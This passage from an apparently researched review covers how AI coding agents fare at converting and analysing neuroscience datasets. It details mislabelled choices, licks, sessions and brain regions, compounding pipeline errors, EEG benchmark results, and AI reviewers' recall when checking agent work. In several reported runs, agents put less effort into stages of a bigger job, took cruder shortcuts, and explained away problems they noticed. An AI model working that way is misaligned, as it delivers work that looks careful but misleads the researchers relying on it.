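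The auditor was itself a language model, so its verdicts on which runs were valid may be wrong. It did not reliably catch analyses that confused the direction of the effect, which made up fewer than 1% of the total, and the researchers corrected those with a simple rule in code. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) argues for judging individual choices across many runs, because a verdict on a whole run does not show which choices were bad or how often they recur. Zhang and Branson's grading is similar, but it covers only six runs per dataset.

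### Are agents any worse than people?

Since 70 teams of specialists produced 70 workflows, it is unfair to expect six runs to agree on every choice. Whether to leave imaging data at 11 frames per second or interpolate it to 30, for example, depends on taste and purpose, and two good postdocs could easily choose differently. We also don't know how often people would make the agents' mistakes. Zhang and Branson had one reference solution for each dataset, so we can't tell from their study how much several experts would have differed from each other, or how many would have missed the note about dropped frames.

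But these are different kinds of disagreement. The Brainhack teams disagreed about how to define a ripple, which no file in the dataset could have settled. The runs on the developing mice differed on when each video frame was taken, even though a file in the dataset gave those times. Stretching the signal was therefore a mistake rather than an alternative definition of alignment, and it would have been a mistake for a human analyst too. Human disagreement about definitions doesn't excuse such errors or make them less harmful.

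Even when every choice is defensible, a single agent run makes the answer look more settled than it is. The many-analyst studies could report a range because they had many analysts. A user who runs an agent once gets one dataset and one decoder score, and no sign that the next run would have used bins 20 times as wide. A paper by a single human analyst doesn't show the range either, but a person tends to keep the same habits from one dataset to the next, so colleagues can learn them and ask about them. A lab that has an agent process half its sessions in one run and half in another may have two methods without knowing it.

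Pooling also helps less than the MRI study might suggest. It revealed agreement there because the teams' differences partly cancelled out. Runs of the same model can make the same mistake, which can make the majority wrong. Two of Claude Code's three runs on the developing mice stretched the signal, so a vote among them would have rejected the correct run.

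## Wrong labels for brain regions, sessions and behaviour

A conversion can keep every neuron and process every signal correctly but still label the data wrongly. It may record a left choice as a right one, count one recording as eight, or assign a neuron in the thalamus to the cortex.

Zhang and Branson trace such mistakes to unchecked assumptions and misleading variable names. The difference matters most to people who share data, because clearer names fix the second problem but not always the first. An agent can still assume the wrong meaning for the numbers in a column called `choice`, even though the name is clear.

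### Left choices labelled as right ones

In the IBL's wheel task, the trial table stores each choice as a number: +1 for left, −1 for right and 0 if the mouse did not respond. Most people would guess the opposite, because positive numbers usually lie to the right. The agents had to convert these values to 0 for left and 1 for right. All three Codex runs with GPT-5.4 found the convention in the IBL's own software and got the labels right. All three Claude Code runs with Opus 4.6 reversed them, one of them with this formula:

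new label = (old label + 1) / 2

The formula turns −1 into 0 and +1 into 1, which reverses left and right choices. The agent added a comment that −1 meant left, so a reviewer who compared the code with its comment would have found that they agreed. The formula also turns 0 into 0.5, which the script truncates to 0, so any no-response trial still in the data would have counted as a left choice.

In this task, a "left choice" refers to the side the mouse reports, not the direction in which it moves the pattern. To report a pattern on the left, the mouse moves it to the right, towards the centre of the screen.

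The decoder's accuracy does not reveal the reversal. Swapping all the labels reverses the signs of the trained weights, so every prediction flips along with its label and correct predictions stay correct. If the decoder correctly classified 70% of left trials and 80% of right trials before the swap, it now correctly classifies 80% of the trials labelled "left" and 70% of those labelled "right". Its balanced accuracy is 75% in both cases.

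The three reversed runs scored lower on choice than the Codex runs (56% or 57%, against 62%), but the reversal cannot be the reason. A more likely reason is that they also kept about seven times as many units as they should have. The newer Opus 5 matched the reference's accuracy on choice in all three of its runs, and would have done so with either labelling.

Counting the trials in each category does not help much either. When Zhang and Branson's software pairs an agent's variables with those in the reference, it sorts the shares of trials in each category by size before comparing them. A dataset with 52% left choices and 48% right ones therefore matches one with 48% left and 52% right. Without the sorting, the shares would differ by only four percentage points, which could easily come from a slightly different choice of trials.

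The scientific result, however, comes out backwards. Suppose a neuron in the left hemisphere fires 12 spikes per second before right choices and 8 before left ones. A common measure of its preference is

(right − left) / (right + left) = (12 − 8) / (12 + 8) = +0.2

With reversed labels, the result is −0.2, and a researcher would report that the neuron prefers choices on its own side of the brain when it prefers those on the opposite side. The strength of the preference and its statistical significance do not change. The reversal would therefore not affect a conclusion about whether a brain area carries information about choices, but it would produce the wrong answer about which choice makes the area more active.

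A reversed label can also create or hide an effect when a researcher combines it with other data. The IBL dataset includes the prior, the probability that the pattern would appear on each side. If mice tend to choose the more likely side, reversed choices make them seem to avoid it. If a lab pools sessions that Claude Code converted with sessions that Codex converted, a preference of +0.2 in one half and −0.2 in the other averages to zero.

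### The side instructed and the side licked

In the recordings from mice that lick left or right in two contexts, the agents had to label each trial with the side that the mouse licked. The trial data contain fields called `R` and `L`, which look like the answer. In fact, `R` marks the trials on which right was the correct side, and the mouse may have licked the other one. An analyst can work out the real direction from the outcome:

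| Correct side | Outcome | Side licked |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Hit | Right |
| Right | Miss | Left |
| Left | Hit | Left |
| Left | Miss | Right |

Claude Code's first run used this logic. Codex's second run used another good method, looking up the first lick after the signal to respond. The other four runs copied `R` directly without comparing it with the hits and misses or the lick times, although the same file held both.

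Suppose a mouse licks the correct side on 80 of 100 trials. The copied label is right on those 80 trials and wrong on the other 20. Those 20 errors are the only trials that can show whether a neuron follows the instruction or the action, because the two are the same on every correct trial.

Imagine one neuron that always signals the instructed side and another that always signals the side the mouse is about to lick:

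| | Agrees with the real lick | Agrees with the copied label | Agrees with a label that is wrong on a random 20% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron that follows the instruction | 80% | 100% | 68% |
| Neuron that follows the lick | 100% | 80% | 80% |

With the copied label, the instruction neuron appears to control licking, and the neuron that actually predicts licking looks like an unreliable version of it. Random mistakes would have done less harm, because they would have weakened both neurons' relationships with licking but left the lick neuron as the better predictor. The copied label removes the distinction that the original study, *Separating cognitive and motor processes in the behaving mouse*, was about.

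Here too, nobody could have picked out the correctly labelled runs from their decoder accuracy. The reference scored 62% on lick direction, and the four mislabelled runs scored between 64% and 66%. The two correctly labelled runs scored 69% and 61%, though the one at 61% had also lost 32 of the 44 sessions. The comparison with the reference is not exact, because the reference has an extra category for missing values. The wrong label would even be easier to decode if the recorded neurons followed the instruction more closely than the lick.

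People make this kind of mistake too. In 2026 Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, including Branson, tested agents on tracking animals in video and calculating features of their behaviour. They report in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* that their own reference code had calculated angle flips incorrectly. They also found errors in a scientist's definitions of the features, which had survived several rounds of peer review. The agents kept failing on two other features because the team's test was too strict. An agent that disagrees with a human reference is therefore not always wrong. For the lick labels, though, the recorded lick times show which labels are correct.

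### One recording split into several

The Allen Institute used two kinds of microscope in its visual task, one that films a single layer, or plane, of the brain and one that films up to eight planes at once. The release stores each plane in its own file, with an `ophys_experiment_id` unique to that plane and an `ophys_session_id` shared by all planes from the same recording. An analyst who wants one entry per session has to group the files by `ophys_session_id`.

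All six original runs treated every plane as a separate session. Every agent had described the difference between an experiment and a session in its own notes, and one had loaded the session numbers, but none grouped the files by session number. If a user had asked these agents to explain the difference, they would probably have done so correctly. Zhang and Branson put this mistake under both headings. Many labs use "experiment" and "session" to mean the same thing, so the terms are easy to confuse, but the agents could have used the Allen Institute's tutorial code to correct the error.

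Splitting a recording by plane hides the fact that its neurons were recorded at the same time. In a recording with eight planes of 50 neurons each, the 400 neurons form 79,800 pairs (n(n − 1)/2) whose activity a researcher can compare moment by moment. After the split, each plane has 1,225 pairs, for a total of 9,800. The other 88% are lost, including every pair that spans two depths or two brain areas.

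The split also copies the behaviour. If the mouse performed 300 trials, the converted file has eight sessions with the same 300 trials in each, and counting them without removing duplicates gives 2,400. This can also lead to pseudoreplication, because eight copies of the same hour of behaviour look like eight consistent sessions. The decoder's test is also less independent than it seems, because it holds back trials at random and the same trial can be in the training data for one plane and the test data for another. That probably matters little for a simple linear decoder, but a larger model could memorise what happened on the trial.

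The split may partly explain why Claude Code's first run scored below the reference on running speed, even though the run left the Allen traces unchanged. The reference decoder could combine neurons from all planes of a recording, while the agent's decoder could use only one plane at a time.

The session count is an unreliable check for this mistake. Splitting raises the count and leaving recordings out lowers it, so a run that does both can end up close to the expected total. Claude Code's third run had 14% fewer sessions than the reference despite the splitting, so it must also have left some recordings out.

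This error would not affect some analyses. A researcher can measure how each neuron responds to each picture one plane at a time, and anyone can rejoin the planes if the converted file keeps the shared session number. But comparing two agents would not have revealed the error, because Claude Code and Codex both made it in every run. Their disagreement about the IBL choices, by contrast, would have prompted a closer look.

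### How a neuron gets its region label

Neuroscientists often want to know which brain areas carry a signal, so each neuron needs a region label. For recordings from the surface of the cortex, researchers can map the visual areas by testing which part of the visual field activates each patch. For a probe deep in the brain, they usually have to reconstruct its path after the experiment. The ten labs in *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* shared a procedure for this:

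1. The probe leaves a trail of fluorescent dye. After the experiment, the researchers remove the brain and image it section by section under a microscope.
2. Software aligns these images with the Allen Common Coordinate Framework, a standard three-dimensional atlas of the mouse brain. This step is called registration.
3. A person traces the dye through the aligned images, which gives the path of the probe through the atlas.
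4. The researchers adjust the position of the channels along that path with the help of electrical landmarks. In this study the landmark was the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where slow voltage fluctuations are especially strong.
5. Each channel takes the name of the region at its position. Each unit then takes the region of its channel, usually the one where its spikes are largest.

An agent that converts published data normally performs only the last part of step 5. It still has to choose the right positions, because there are three versions of each probe's path: what the experimenters planned, what they read from the instrument that held the probe, and what they reconstructed from the dye.

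These can differ a great deal. All ten labs aimed at the same spot. At the surface of the brain, the instrument's readings were on average 104 micrometres from the plan, because experimenters shift the probe slightly to avoid blood vessels and other irregularities. The dye tracks were 356 micrometres from the plan on average, and their angle differed from the planned one by 7.5 degrees. Even if a probe enters at exactly the right point, a tilt of that size moves its tip sideways by

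4 mm × tan(7.5°) ≈ 0.53 mm

at the planned depth of 4 millimetres. Several probes missed the two areas of the thalamus that they were supposed to reach. The team found no sign that particular labs were to blame, and differences in brain size did not explain the errors.

Labelling a neuron with the planned region is therefore much like copying `R` for the side licked, because both record what was supposed to happen. An agent may do this when it lacks better information. The ten labs could not complete the tissue work for 8 of their 121 sessions and left those sessions out. But Zhang and Branson's format requires a region for every neuron, so an agent has to enter one even when the true region is unknown.

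The distances above measure how far probes ended up from their planned positions, so they don't show how accurate the final labels are. The ten-lab team considers the dye reconstruction accurate. It also trained a classifier to identify a recording's region from five electrical features, such as firing rate. The classifier was highly accurate, which would be impossible if the labels were arbitrary. However, this test is partly circular, because the researchers had already used one of the five features, the strength of the slow voltage fluctuations, to position the channels.

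Small errors in position matter mainly near the boundaries between regions. If labels might be off by 100 micrometres in either direction, a third of a region 600 micrometres thick is close enough to an edge for its labels to be in doubt. This uncertainty exists before an agent processes the data, and a converted file that contains only region names does not record it.

### How region labels can go wrong in conversion

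Coordinates can be interpreted reliably only with the atlas they belong to. The ten-lab team attributes the angle differences largely to a mismatch between the Allen atlas and the coordinate system that surgeons use, and a later, corrected atlas resolves this mismatch. An agent that looks up coordinates from one atlas version in the region map of another will still get a valid region name for almost every channel, but some of the names will be wrong.

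Region names can be misread even when the atlas is right, because atlases divide the brain at several levels of detail. In the Allen atlas, the primary visual cortex is `VISp` and its fifth layer is `VISp5`. A script that searches for exactly `VISp` misses every neuron with a layer in its label, while one that accepts any name beginning with `VISp` finds the layers but also picks up `VISpm` and `VISpl`, which are different visual areas. Zhang and Branson's reference for the Allen data labels each neuron by both area and depth, so one area appears under several names, and a user who counts the names will overestimate the number of regions.

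The ten labs' target was −2.24 millimetres from the midline, with the minus sign indicating the hemisphere. If a script drops the sign, the probe's recorded position moves 4.48 millimetres to the mirror-image point in the other hemisphere, where all the regions have the same names. A neuron that prefers choices on the opposite side then appears to prefer choices on its own side, just as it would if the choice labels were reversed. If an agent makes both mistakes, they cancel out in that analysis, but both labels are still wrong for any other.

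Labs can write free text in the `location` column for electrodes in NWB files. "V1", "VISp" and "left visual cortex" might all refer to the same place, and an entry might give the electrode's intended target instead of its reconstructed position. Incomplete entries also cause errors. In the SpikeLab test, incomplete tags led Claude Sonnet to the wrong auditory recording.

Joining units to channels correctly depends on keeping the lists in the same order. In the invented session from the first section, 110 of 900 units passed quality control. If a script filters the units but then takes the first 110 entries from the unfiltered list of regions, the resulting list has the right length, but nearly every entry belongs to another unit. Claude Code's first run on the virtual-corridor data included a check that there were as many region labels as neurons. This check is sensible, but it would not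 detect labels in the wrong order.

Reversed channel order would do the most damage. Some software numbers channels from the tip of the probe and some from the top. Suppose a probe has 384 channels spread evenly over 3.84 millimetres, one every 10 micrometres, and channel 0 is at the tip. If a script reads the list of regions from the wrong end, channel k gets the label of channel 383 − k, and its position is wrong by

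|383 − 2k| × 10 micrometres

The error is 3.83 millimetres at either end of the probe, 10 micrometres in the middle and 1.92 millimetres on average. The invented probe below passes through the same five regions as the ones in the ten-lab study:

| Region | True channels | A unit on channel | Gets the label of channel | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 290–383 | 340 | 43 | Posterior thalamus |
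| Hippocampus, CA1 | 230–289 | 260 | 123 | Lateral posterior thalamus |
| Hippocampus, dentate gyrus | 160–229 | 190 | 193 | None (still dentate gyrus) |
| Lateral posterior thalamus | 80–159 | 120 | 263 | Hippocampus, CA1 |
| Posterior thalamus | 0–79 | 40 | 343 | Visual cortex |

Only 64 of the 384 channels keep the right label. A researcher would report visual responses in the wrong part of the thalamus and might well find the result interesting. All five regions are still in the file, each with the same number of channels as before, and a spot check near the middle of the probe would not reveal the error.

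### Whether agents have made region errors

Zhang and Branson's outcome checks could not have caught such a reversal. Their decoder uses the activity of all neurons and ignores region labels, so its accuracy would stay the same. The counts of neurons and sessions would not change either. The human graders' questions cover data loading, neural processing, the input and output variables, and efficiency. Region labels could come up under neural processing, but no question is specifically about them. The most dramatic regional error in the study, the Codex run that left out the primary visual cortex, came from a hidden filter rather than a wrong label.

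The closest test elsewhere is in *The AI Neuroscientist* (2026), which describes an agent for functional near-infrared spectroscopy, a method that tracks blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp. The developers showed three agents two maps of brain activity and asked whether each made anatomical sense for a right-hand movement. One map correctly showed activity over the left motor cortex. For the other, the developers rotated the sensor positions by 90 degrees, so the activity ran from front to back.

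All three agents accepted the correct map. The two agents that used GPT-5-nano often accepted the rotated one too, and the agent that used Claude Sonnet 5 said only that it was partly consistent. Each agent scored about 0.5 out of 1. This suggests that an agent may not notice a misplaced map even when it examines the map directly. But GPT-5-nano is a small model, the data came from people, and the agents had to judge labels instead of producing them.

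In one task in *BrainPilot* (2026), agents had to redraw the outline of a brain region on a different image grid. Of 16 runs, 14 scored 0.70 and two got full marks. A score of 0.70 means the output fell short of the grader's standard, but not necessarily that the region was in the wrong place.

The misaligned infant scans from NeuroPilot, the brain-imaging agent, are an example from real data, because the misalignment put the map of brain regions in the wrong place. But the error arose because registration failed in a pipeline that the agent ran, not because the agent chose the wrong label.

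None of these evaluations documents an agent assigning recorded neurons to the wrong region. That risk is an inference from how region labels are made and from the mistakes agents made when labelling choices, licks and sessions.

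## Why full pipelines fail when single steps succeed

In the conversion benchmark, agents made most decisions acceptably but rarely completed a run without a mistake. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a job takes N decisions, and an agent gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, then

chance of a flawless run = pᴺ

Zhang and Branson graded about 26 decisions per run, which gives:

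| Reliability per decision | Flawless runs |
|---|---|
| 87% (older models, graded by a person) | 3% |
| 91% (Opus 5, graded by AI reviewers) | 9% |
| 95% | 26% |
| 99% | 77% |
| 99.6% | 90% |

An agent that is right 95% of the time sounds dependable, but about three in four of its conversions would contain a mistake.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that once an agent is fairly accurate, a small further gain lets it complete much longer tasks. By the same formula, an agent that is 98% accurate per decision has an even chance of getting through 34 decisions without a mistake, while at 99% it has an even chance of getting through 69. The paper also found that models do not keep the same accuracy throughout a long task, so these figures are only a guide.

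### When mistakes come in clusters

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but they aren't. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats it only as a baseline, because dependence can push the true figure well above or below the formula's result.

Suppose an agent gets 99% of decisions right on the easy half of datasets and 75% right on the hard half. Its average is still 87%, but 39% of its runs are flawless, compared with 3% if all datasets were equally hard. Nearly all of the flawless runs are on the easy datasets. Flawless runs can also be rarer than they would be if mistakes were independent. At 95% reliability, a run has 1.3 mistakes on average, and if those were spread so evenly that every run had at least one, no run would be flawless.

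The conversion benchmark looks more like the first case, since two of the eight datasets accounted for 7 of the 11 runs that passed every outcome check. A researcher with a hard dataset could therefore run the agent many times without getting a clean result. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a similar pattern in which runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

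Mistakes also depend on each other within a run, because later steps reuse the results of earlier ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives two examples, a missing filter and a wrong ID, which can affect every later step and produce output that is consistent but wrong. The reversed choice labels in the IBL data were a mistake of this kind.

Whether a full pipeline succeeds therefore depends a lot on whether the agent catches its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs anything, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, about 60% of runs are clean.

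Wang and colleagues had a Claude model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of general-purpose agents, mostly on research questions. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against it appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample excludes runs in which an agent recovered, so we can't tell from this sample how often agents repair their mistakes. But the agents that failed often seem to have had the information they needed.

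### Seven stages from fly video to statistics

The most direct comparison of single steps with a whole pipeline is *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, by Horstmann, Lin and colleagues. Its pipeline starts with video of fruit flies walking in a circular arena while researchers use light to control chosen neurons, a technique called optogenetics. It ends with a statistical test of whether controlling those neurons changes how long the flies' feet stay on the ground.

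The team divided the work into seven stages, each of which would take an expert hours to months to program. For each stage, the team asked what would persuade a scientist to use the agent's solution instead of their own, and turned the answer into a numerical standard. Agents usually developed their code on 3 videos, and the team then ran it on all 44.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each attempted every stage three times in its developer's own program (Claude Code and Codex, respectively) and three times in Terminus, the simple terminal harness from the conversion benchmark, for a total of 12 runs per stage.

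| Stage | The agent's task | Standard for a pass | Runs that passed (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | Follow each fly's position and heading | At least as accurate as a published tracking program | 0 |
| Registration | Convert pixels to millimetres and clean up gaps | Arena centre within 5 pixels, among other limits | 8 |
| Keypoint tracking | Train a model to find 21 points on the body | Error at most 1.5 times the experts' | 9 |
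| Feature computation | Calculate measures of movement from given equations | For most measures, average error within 1% of a standard deviation | 10 |
| Behaviour classification | Train a model to recognise walking | Balanced accuracy at least 95% of the experts' | 11 |
| Gait segmentation | Mark when each foot is on the ground | Agreement with the experts' method at least 95% of that method's own accuracy | 2 |
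| Statistical comparison | Test ten genetic lines of fly for an effect | All ten lines right at three levels of significance | 8 |

For the stages that the team graded video by video, a run passed only if about 95% of the videos met the standard.

The standards were strict, but the exact threshold made little difference for most stages. Doubling the tolerances left 92% of verdicts unchanged. The exception was gait segmentation, where passes rose from 2 to 8. In body tracking, Claude Code and Codex both scored about 0.02 on a scale where 1 is a pass, meaning their tracking error was roughly 50 times that of the published program.

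### The same stages in one pipeline

The team then asked Claude Code and Codex to complete the whole pipeline. In six of the 12 runs, the prompt contained only the data and the scientific goal, while in the other six it also included instructions for all seven stages. No run passed the final statistical comparison, and the detailed instructions made little difference to the score.

For the six runs with detailed instructions, the team could also grade some of the earlier stages. This table compares them with the same two agents' six attempts at each stage on its own:

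| Stage | Passed on its own (of 6) | Passed within the pipeline (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0 | 0 |
| Registration | 5 | 1 |
| Keypoint tracking | 6 | 1 |
| Behaviour classification | 5 | 3 |
| Statistical comparison | 4 | 0 |

The agents did the same work less reliably when it was part of a bigger job. Bad tracking cannot explain this drop in the middle three rows, because the team graded those stages without using the agent's output from earlier ones. Multiplying the success rates of steps tested separately would therefore overestimate how well an agent does on the full pipeline.

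In the final results, Claude Code got 47% of the genetic lines right with either prompt, and Codex got 30% with the detailed prompt and 23% with the short one. These scores make the agents look better than they were, because across the 12 runs they detected only 1 of 48 real effects. That implies four lines with an effect per run and six without, so a script that always answered "no effect" would have scored 60%. The agents also got some of the lines without an effect wrong.

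To find where the pipelines broke, the team replaced the inputs to the agents' code with correct ones. The table shows the share of lines that the final stage then got right.

| Inputs to the final stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 47% | 30% |
| Own work, but from correct body tracking | 53% | 33% |
| Correct results from every earlier stage | 93% | 83% |
| Final stage as a separate task | 100% | 73% |

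Correct tracking hardly helped, although tracking was the stage that agents had done worst. Gait segmentation, the stage between tracking and the statistics, supplies the foot-contact times that the test compares, and neither agent had passed it even as a separate task. Given correct tracking, the gait code from the full pipelines still failed in all six runs and scored lower than the code from the separate task.

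Giving the final stage correct results from every earlier stage improved its output greatly, so most of the errors came from those earlier stages. Claude Code still got 2 of 30 lines wrong. Horstmann and colleagues attribute this partly to weaknesses in the final stage's code, but three runs are too few to be sure.

### Agents without a score to aim for

Agents improved their drafts and chose the best one more reliably when the task supplied a measure of success. For keypoint tracking, they had labelled images and a target error. Every run with more than one draft ended with a better version than it started with, and agents submitted their best version in 9 of 11. For body tracking, agents had only the video and had to judge for themselves whether the tracking was good. In 6 of the 8 runs with more than one draft, they did not submit their best version, and in 4 they submitted one worse than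 their first.

Body tracking is also a harder problem, so the missing score may not be the whole explanation. But the team saw a similar effect within one task. An early version of the keypoint prompt did not specify how results would be judged, and agents tended to submit poor models. After the team added the measure and a target, agents checked their progress against them.

A scientist with no score to check against would look at the results, for instance by drawing the tracked positions over the video. Agents did this too, but it rarely helped. The team examined every case where Claude Code or Codex looked at images to answer a question, and failures outnumbered improvements in every task where this happened. Sometimes the image didn't contain the information the agent needed. At other times the agent misread the image, or noticed the problem and explained it away.

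In one run, Codex tried to rotate images of flies so that they all pointed the same way, but a bug left them visibly crooked. The agent looked at an image, noticed the poor alignment and attributed it to the wings skewing its estimate of the body's direction. It added a filter to ignore the wings and looked again. The alignment had not improved, but the agent judged it acceptable and went on to train a model. In another run, Claude Code correctly guessed that its keypoint model always put the head at the same end of the image. It displayed two images to check, but misread which way one of the flies was pointing.

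These agents had a useful suspicion and chose a sensible check, so a log of their work would look careful, but the check failed because they couldn't reliably see what was in the picture. Terminus does not let a model view images, yet Opus scored higher on body tracking and gait segmentation in Terminus than in Claude Code.

### Less work on a bigger job

Agents also put less into each stage of the full pipeline. Claude Code trained its keypoint models for fewer passes through the data. Codex used data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images to make a model more robust, in every separate keypoint run but not in the full pipeline. The full pipeline's walking classifiers also lacked measures that summarise movement over several frames, which every separate submission had included.

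The resources they used tell the same story. Adding up the averages for the seven separate tasks and comparing them with the full pipeline gives:

| | Seven separate tasks | Full pipeline, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, text and code written | 197,000 tokens | 89,000 tokens |
| Claude Code, time | 8.1 hours | 5.0 hours |
| Codex, text and code written | 184,000 tokens | 70,000 tokens |
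| Codex, time | 2.4 hours | 1.0 hour |

Some of the difference is harmless, since separate tasks repeat file inspection and set-up. But the agents wrote less than half as much, and set-up alone seems unlikely to explain that.

With only the short prompt, agents also merged stages or replaced them with cruder methods. Only the first and last stages remained in every run. The run that merged the most stages got one line of ten right. Runs that stayed close to the experts' seven stages could also give poor results, because one poor shortcut at an important stage was enough to spoil them.

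Careless file handling caused a surprising number of failures. Nearly half of the keypoint and walking models from the pipelines with detailed instructions broke the required interface, so the team could not run them. This never happened when agents submitted one model at a time, although the instructions were the same. The spread of the published scores suggests that all three walking classifier failures were of this kind, and that every walking classifier the team could run met the standard. This part of the decline is less worrying scientifically, because a model that won't load is easy to notice. The keypoint results are more worrying, because two of the three usable models also seem to have been too inaccurate.

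Other failures came from poor judgement about time. In four cases, an agent stopped a training job after overestimating its running time by a factor of 13 to 42. The command that lists running programs reports processor time summed over all cores, and the agents read this as elapsed time. In one run, Claude Code stopped a job after 11 minutes because it thought the job had taken 7.6 hours. An agent in Terminus abandoned one keypoint model after three passes through the data because its progress had "plateaued", then switched to a model that started out worse and let that one keep training. In two runs, Claude Code tried to stop one of its own scripts and shut itself down as well. Small benchmarks rarely reveal such problems because their jobs finish in seconds.

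### What the agents did well

The agents that failed were capable of expert work. Several of their keypoint models and walking classifiers matched or beat the scientists' own. The agents worked much as a good engineer would when they had labelled examples and a numerical score to improve.

The agents also knew a good deal about flies. The gait instructions described the two phases of a step only as the foot being on or off the ground, and did not explain how to detect them. In 8 of 12 runs, the agent reasoned that as the fly walks forward, a planted foot moves backwards relative to the body and a lifted foot swings forwards. In 10 runs, the final code measured this movement along the fly's own body axis. Most of these solutions still failed the standard, so understanding the biology correctly did not guarantee sufficiently accurate code.

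In all six of its full-pipeline runs, Claude Code worked on another part of the pipeline while a long job was running. When agents kept failing registration on particular videos, the team investigated and found flipped coordinates in its own reference data.

### Short and long EEG recordings

The fly study covers only one pipeline. *EEGAgentBench* (Wu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of EEG analysis, allows a broader comparison of short and long tasks. It tested 29 language models on 1,072 questions. For every task except the written questions, a model could use ten fixed tools to request measurements, such as the power in a frequency band, but could not see the raw signal.

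| Task | Length of recording | Median model | Best model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer medical questions about EEG | None | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Identify eye or muscle artefacts | 2 seconds | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Tell a normal recording from a seizure | 24 seconds | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Tell two kinds of dementia from healthy ageing | 5 to 22 minutes | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
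| Find every seizure | 12 minutes to 4 hours | 0.28 | 0.55 | |
| Label sleep stages every 30 seconds | 6 to 23 hours | 0.21 | 0.49 | |

The scores are accuracy for the written questions and forms of the F1 score for the rest.

Scores are clearly lower on the long tasks, but length can't be the only reason. The dementia task requires a single answer about a fairly short recording, and the median model scored below chance on it. The tasks also differ in difficulty and scoring, so we can learn little about the effect of length by comparing rows.

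Sleep staging gives a better comparison because the task stays the same while the recordings vary in length. Scores for 28 of the 29 models were lower on recordings of at least 20 hours than on those under 8 hours, typically by 44%. This test may exaggerate the effect of length, because the longest recordings probably also include more time awake, which gives a model more chances to mistake waking for sleep.

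In seizure detection, a low score would mean missed seizures or false alarms for a doctor. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model on this task, raised false alarms on 12% of seizure-free recordings but missed the seizures in 49% of recordings with seizures. GLM-5.1 missed fewer (29%) but raised false alarms on 96% of seizure-free recordings.

Weak models also gave up early, much as agents in the fly study took shortcuts. On sleep staging, the five best models overall typically made 13 tool requests per recording, while the five worst typically made none and so labelled a night's sleep without examining the signal.

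These results measure how well models gather evidence through a fixed set of tools. A coding agent like Claude Code would not normally be limited to those tools and could write its own analysis or install established sleep-staging software. The scores are also somewhat low by design, because Wu and colleagues removed questions that all five models in a screening panel had solved. They ran each model only once per question.

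### Starting from raw or processed data

Ganjam, Surana and colleagues (2025) report in *NeuroDiscoveryBench* that agents do better when someone else has already completed the early stages of an analysis, as we would expect if those stages cause most of the trouble. The benchmark has about 70 questions based on three Allen Institute publications, such as which type of neuron is most common in a region. For questions that needed complicated data preparation, the developers wrote one version that starts from the original files and another from processed ones.

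Ganjam and colleagues' own analysis agent, DataVoyager, answered 35% of the questions correctly using GPT-5.1. Scores were only 6% and 8% in two tests without the data, one of which allowed web search, so the agent was getting most of its correct answers from analysis rather than memory. Ganjam and colleagues say the raw versions were "much harder" because agents struggled to transform the data. This agrees with the fly study, where the final stage worked well on correct inputs. But they don't report separate scores for the two versions, so we don't know how much harder the raw ones were. They had also used DataVoyager to check that the questions were answerable, which may have favoured it.

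### How far the fly results generalise

Horstmann and colleagues observed these failures directly in only one pipeline, but they expect similar ones wherever a task demands high precision, involves large datasets and many stages, and relies on looking at the results. Analyzing neural recordings often fits that description. People who curate spikes or check cell outlines spend much of their time looking at images, and an agent that can't see that a fly is crooked may also miss a misplaced outline.

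The conversion benchmark shows the same gap between single steps and whole runs, even though its agents did have a score to aim for, the decoder's accuracy. That score measures only part of what makes a conversion correct, whereas keypoint error measures almost exactly what the fly researchers wanted from that stage.

A bigger reason for caution is that the fly study tested only older models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Results from the EEG benchmark suggest that newer models have improved most on long tasks. On finding seizures, GPT-5.4 scored 0.07 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.55. On sleep staging, GPT-5.4 scored 0.15, with labels that agreed with the experts' no better than chance, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.49. A current agent would probably get further through the fly pipeline but might still not finish it, since newer models did not complete more runs successfully in the conversion benchmark's outcome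 checks.

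## How well AI reviewers catch the mistakes

A lab without time to check an agent's conversion can have a second agent check it. Whether this helps depends on how many real mistakes the reviewer finds and how much correct work it flags by mistake.

Zhang and Branson measured both. They had Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4) review all 48 original runs, using the same questions and five grades as the human graders. Each reviewer had the conversion script, the agent's notes and the full log of its work. It reviewed every run under two conditions:

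- With the reference, it also had the experts' own conversion and a document explaining each of their decisions.
- Unaided, it had only the dataset's paper, the published code and the task description to compare the work with.

The unaided condition matches ordinary use. People ask an agent to convert a dataset because nobody has written a conversion they trust, so the reviewer usually has no reference to compare against.

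### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how well a reviewer finds mistakes:

recall = mistakes flagged / all mistakes

precision = mistakes flagged / all flags

Zhang, the first human grader, marked 159 of the 1,236 decisions as mistakes, and the comparison treats those grades as the truth. Unaided Claude flagged 132 decisions, of which 45 were mistakes and 87 were false alarms. It missed the other 114 mistakes. Its recall was 28% (45/159) and its precision was 34% (45/132).

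| Reviewer | Mistakes caught (of 159) | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Mistakes among the decisions it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, unaided | 45 | 87 | 28% | 34% | 10% |
| Codex, unaided | 89 | 234 | 56% | 28% | 8% |
| Claude, with reference | 114 | 219 | 72% | 34% | 5% |
| Codex, with reference | 137 | 332 | 86% | 29% | 3% |
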